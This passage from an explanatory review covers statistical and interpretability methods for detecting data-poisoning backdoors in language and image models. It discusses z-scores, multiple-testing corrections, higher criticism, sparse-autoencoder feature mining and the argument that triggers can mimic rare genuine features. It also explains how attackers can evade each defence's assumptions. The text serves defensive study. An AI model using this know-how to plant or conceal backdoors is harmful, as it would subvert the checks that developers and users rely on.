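The first step is still needed, because a model's reactions alone can point to the wrong words. *CSO-LLM* (2026) examined a sentiment model with a poisoning rate of 0.5% and the trigger "Tell me seriously". It ranked three-word combinations by how strongly they pushed the model towards "positive". The trigger ranked 1,892nd, behind combinations with words that express approval, such as "beautifully" and "wunderbar".

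The data filters that language model developers already use are no substitute for testing each pattern, because they score each document's quality on its own and don't check which patterns go with which outputs. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran published collections of poisoned text and their clean counterparts through several such filters. The shares of poisoned and clean text that passed never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. For film reviews with a rare-word trigger, the difference was 3.4 points when the researchers applied the filters individually, and zero in complete filtering pipelines. The 3.4 points came entirely from a filter for unpredictable text, which the published pipelines leave out.

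### Five examples among 100,000 words

The z-score is misleading for very rare words. Suppose a word occurs in five examples, all with one particular label out of ten. Its score is √45 ≈ 6.7, which has a probability of about 1 in 100 billion under a normal curve. The true probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The normal curve is a poor approximation here because the expected number of examples with the label is only 0.5. An exact binomial test avoids this error by calculating the probability directly from the binomial distribution.

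A probability of 1 in 100,000 is small, but engineers test many words. Among 100,000 harmless words that each occur in five examples, about one would have the attacker's label on all five by chance. If the engineers don't know which label the attacker chose, they have to check all ten, and about ten harmless words would have the same label on all five examples.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues used it for their 28,000 words. With 100,000 words and ten labels there are a million tests, so a 5% level becomes 0.00000005 for each test. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole dataset below 5%. The table shows how many examples a trigger would then need to be flagged if it never occurred with any other label.

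| Equally common labels | z-score with 5 examples | Chance that all 5 have one given label | Examples needed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 3.1% | 22 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 0.001% | 8 |
| 100 | 22 | 0.00000001% | 5 |

Fifty matching examples would pass easily in all three cases, but five would pass only with 100 labels. In a two-label dataset such as the film reviews, five matching labels are no evidence, since about 6,250 of every 100,000 words that appear in five examples would have them by chance.

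Engineers who can accept some false alarms can also use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, another common correction, which limits the expected share of false entries on the list instead of the chance of having any. But no correction can distinguish one trigger with five examples from ten harmless words with five examples each, so either all eleven go on the list or none do.

### Combining many weak signals

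Some triggers do not make any single word suspicious. The grammatical template that He and colleagues used makes several words slightly more common under the target label. *BITE* (2022) notes that attacks based on writing style also spread their evidence over many words. The paper's defence, which deletes words with high z-scores, reduced the success of every attack tested, but not to a negligible level.

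Higher criticism is a statistic for this situation. Donoho and Jin introduced it in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004). Instead of asking whether any one result is extreme, it asks whether there are too many fairly unusual results. Engineers would compute a p-value for each of N words, meaning the probability of a link at least as strong by chance, and sort the values from smallest to largest. If p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest, then

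HC = the largest value of (i − Np₍ᵢ₎) ÷ √(Np₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).

The numerator is the number of p-values at or below a certain level minus the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the usual variation in that number. With 100,000 words, chance alone should give about 100 p-values below 0.001. If there are 160, the formula gives 60 ÷ 10 = 6. In a dataset with no links, the maximum would typically be a little above 2, so 6 is strong evidence that something is wrong, even if none of the 160 words passes a Bonferroni correction.

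The dataset-level number wouldn't help with a rare single-word trigger. If one poisoned word has a p-value of 0.00001, about one innocent word will have a p-value that low too, and adding the poisoned word raises the formula's value at that level from about 0 to 1. The number also doesn't identify which words to inspect.

The larger difficulty is that many ordinary words have real links to labels. A clean set of film reviews would score very high because "amazing" is more common in positive reviews and "boring" in negative ones. *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* (Donoho and Kipnis, 2020) describes a version of the method that could reduce this problem. It runs an exact binomial test on each category in two tables of counts and combines the p-values. Engineers could use it to compare the words in suspect positive reviews with those in trusted positive reviews, so that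 "amazing" would be common in both tables. The paper studies differences in a small, unknown subset of categories, such as 30 words out of 100,000. There seems to be no published test of higher criticism on backdoored text, and a trusted set from another year or website would differ even without a backdoor.

### Why text is the easy case

A computer can list every word in a dataset and count its labels in one pass, but there is no such list for images. The main obstacle is that a real sticker never produces the same pixels twice. Light, distance and angle change them, so a count of exact patterns would record many different patches with one example each. Engineers would first need a detector that recognises all of them as the same sticker. The number of tests is a smaller problem. Even a patch of 3 by 3 grey pixels has 256⁹, or about 5 × 10²¹, possible patterns, but with ten labels, 24 identical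 patches under one label would still be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction.

Styles and meanings pose the same problem in text, and researchers have recently tried to list them using language models. *UNMASK* (2026) shows a model batches of training examples without their labels and prompts it to propose recurring patterns. Each proposal includes a yes-or-no rule that a program can apply to any text, so engineers could calculate a z-score for a sentence structure as easily as for a word. The model might still miss a rare trigger because the trigger may not recur within a batch. If five of 10,000 examples contained it and each batch held 100, the chance that any batch contained at least two of them would be only about 10%.

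Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead list the concepts in each text. A sparse autoencoder is a network that separates a language model's internal activity into many features, most of which respond to something a person can name, such as mentions of dogs. They used one with 61,521 described features and recorded which features each text activated. They then looked for pairs of features that occurred together unusually often but had unrelated descriptions. In a test, they mixed ten texts with an artificial link, such as Croatian text full of emojis, into 990 others. The method found the link, while a language model that read the same texts found it only for some orderings of the data.

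There are about 1.9 billion pairs, so chance matches are again a problem, and a larger one. Jiang and colleagues rank the pairs by normalised pointwise mutual information, which reaches its maximum of 1 whenever two features occur only together. Two features that appear once each, in the same text, therefore get the same score as two that appear only together in ten texts. Gardner and colleagues criticise unnormalised mutual information for this reason and prefer the z-score, which takes the number of examples into account.

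Text for language models often has no labels either. When the data pairs instructions with responses, engineers can treat a feature of the response as the label. Jiang and colleagues did this with the data used to fine-tune Tülu 3, an openly documented language model. In a sample of 10,000 examples, they found a link between mathematical notation in the prompt and the word "hope" in the response. The link came from a group of maths problems whose answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". After training on this data, the model sometimes added the phrase to answers about programming. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) confirmed the cause by removing the phrase from the data and retraining the model, which then never used it.

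An attack can also use a whole task as its trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies models that add an attacker's chosen content whenever a user asks for, say, a short verse. The training data contained 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. Since there is no trigger word to test, the method compares the fine-tuned model with the original on 141 candidate tasks and picks the three on which their predictions differ most. It then looks for phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses and never occur in the original's. The auditor can do this without the training data, but the list of candidate tasks must include the trigger task.

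Some poisoned text shares no surface pattern with its trigger at all, as Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025), in *SteganoBackdoor*, showed.

### Rare genuine features

Even if the engineers could list every pattern, a trigger could have exactly the same statistics as a harmless feature. Suppose "wunderbar" occurs in five film reviews, all positive, and an attacker inserts "cf" into five others, all labelled "positive". The two words have the same count, z-score and p-value, although only "wunderbar" expresses praise.

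Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, make this objection in general form. They argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is just another feature, and detecting it is an ill-defined task. They give two kinds of example:

- **A trigger that looks natural.** They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image dataset, and left the labels alone. The trained model then tended to call other animals cats when they wore hats.
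- **A natural feature that works like a trigger.** In unaltered ImageNet data, a tennis ball added to another picture can make a model answer "tennis ball". In CIFAR-10, antlers have a similar effect for deer.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on an assumption to decide whether to flag the hats, the tennis balls or both, even if its designers don't state it. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate group inside the network, others that the trigger is small or that poison lowers accuracy on clean data. An attacker who knows the assumption can design an attack that violates it.

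They propose an assumption that is harder to violate, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be a model's average confidence in the given label, on examples with a certain feature, when exactly k of its training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is how much one more example adds:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

The formal version compares the trigger only with features that occur in the same number of examples, and measures all of them at the same k. For a backdoor to be effective, the model's confidence has to start near zero, since a clean model ignores the trigger, and end high, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to flag the weaker one first.

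Their method doesn't need a list of features. For each experiment, they trained 100,000 small image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10, usually containing half the images. They then estimated how much each training image raises a model's confidence on every other image. Poisoned images strongly support one another in this way, so the method searches for groups of images with unusually strong mutual support. It then removes the 10% of images that appear most often in such groups, or 20% in one experiment.

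The experiments covered eight attacks with poisoning rates from 1.5% to 10%, including some whose poisoned images had correct labels. Before filtering, the models classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly. After filtering and retraining, they classified 83% to 85% correctly. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, partly because the method deletes many clean images. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 deleted images were clean.

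The assumption failed in one experiment where the attacker had poisoned 5% of the images with false labels. Half the dataset still contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the backdoor to reach full strength. Adding one more had no effect, so the measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on 30% of the data instead of half, but they knew which images were poisoned. They didn't test poisoning rates below 1.5%, or 750 images.

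Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many features a model needs occur in only a few training examples, so deleting every rare feature would remove useful knowledge. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) found that networks readily learn a pattern from a few images with the same label. This lets a model learn an unusual road sign from a handful of photographs, but it also lets an attacker plant a backdoor.

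### Sending both kinds to a reviewer

One reply is that engineers don't have to tell triggers from accidents automatically, since they can flag both and let a person decide. This suits a safety check, because a model that relies on the wrong feature is unsafe whether or not someone planted that feature. Jiang and colleagues found the Tülu 3 phrase, which was not an attack, with a method that could also have found a planted one. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) notes that few studies have treated backdoors as accidental correlations, and suggests that methods for each problem could help with the other.

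A reviewer can judge whether a pattern is a good reason for its label, which the counts don't show. "Wunderbar" is a good reason to call a review positive, but "cf" is not. Similarly, a tennis ball is the right reason to answer "tennis ball", but a hat is no reason to answer "cat". The engineers could weaken the link between hats and "cat" by adding pictures of other animals in hats, and this would work whether an attacker or an odd photo collection had caused the link. The origin still matters for other decisions. If all five suspicious examples came from one contractor, the engineers would want to recheck everything else the contractor supplied.

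The reply works only if the list is short enough to read. With ten labels and 100,000 words that occur five times each, about ten words would make the list by chance, and a reviewer could check them in minutes. With two labels, about 6,250 would, and checking them at one minute each would take more than 100 hours. Genuine links make both lists longer. An insertion test can shorten them by removing words that have no effect on the trained model, but "wunderbar" and the trigger would both pass, so a person would still have to judge the meaning. Natural-looking triggers are harder to judge because a reviewer may see nothing wrong with a few cats wearing hats.

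If the review uncovers an attack, the engineers may be able to find out exactly what triggers it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers can't keep a trigger secret by choosing a complicated rule for it if the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned data. The model had to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples, drawn in the same way, can learn it by repeating the training.

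In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could recover secret rules that were simple enough for the attack to work, and attacks using rules too hard to recover failed. Kaneko stresses that recovering a rule is different from detecting that a backdoor exists. To recover the rule, the defender needs examples correctly marked as having or lacking the trigger, and an attacker can make examples with the trigger very hard to find.
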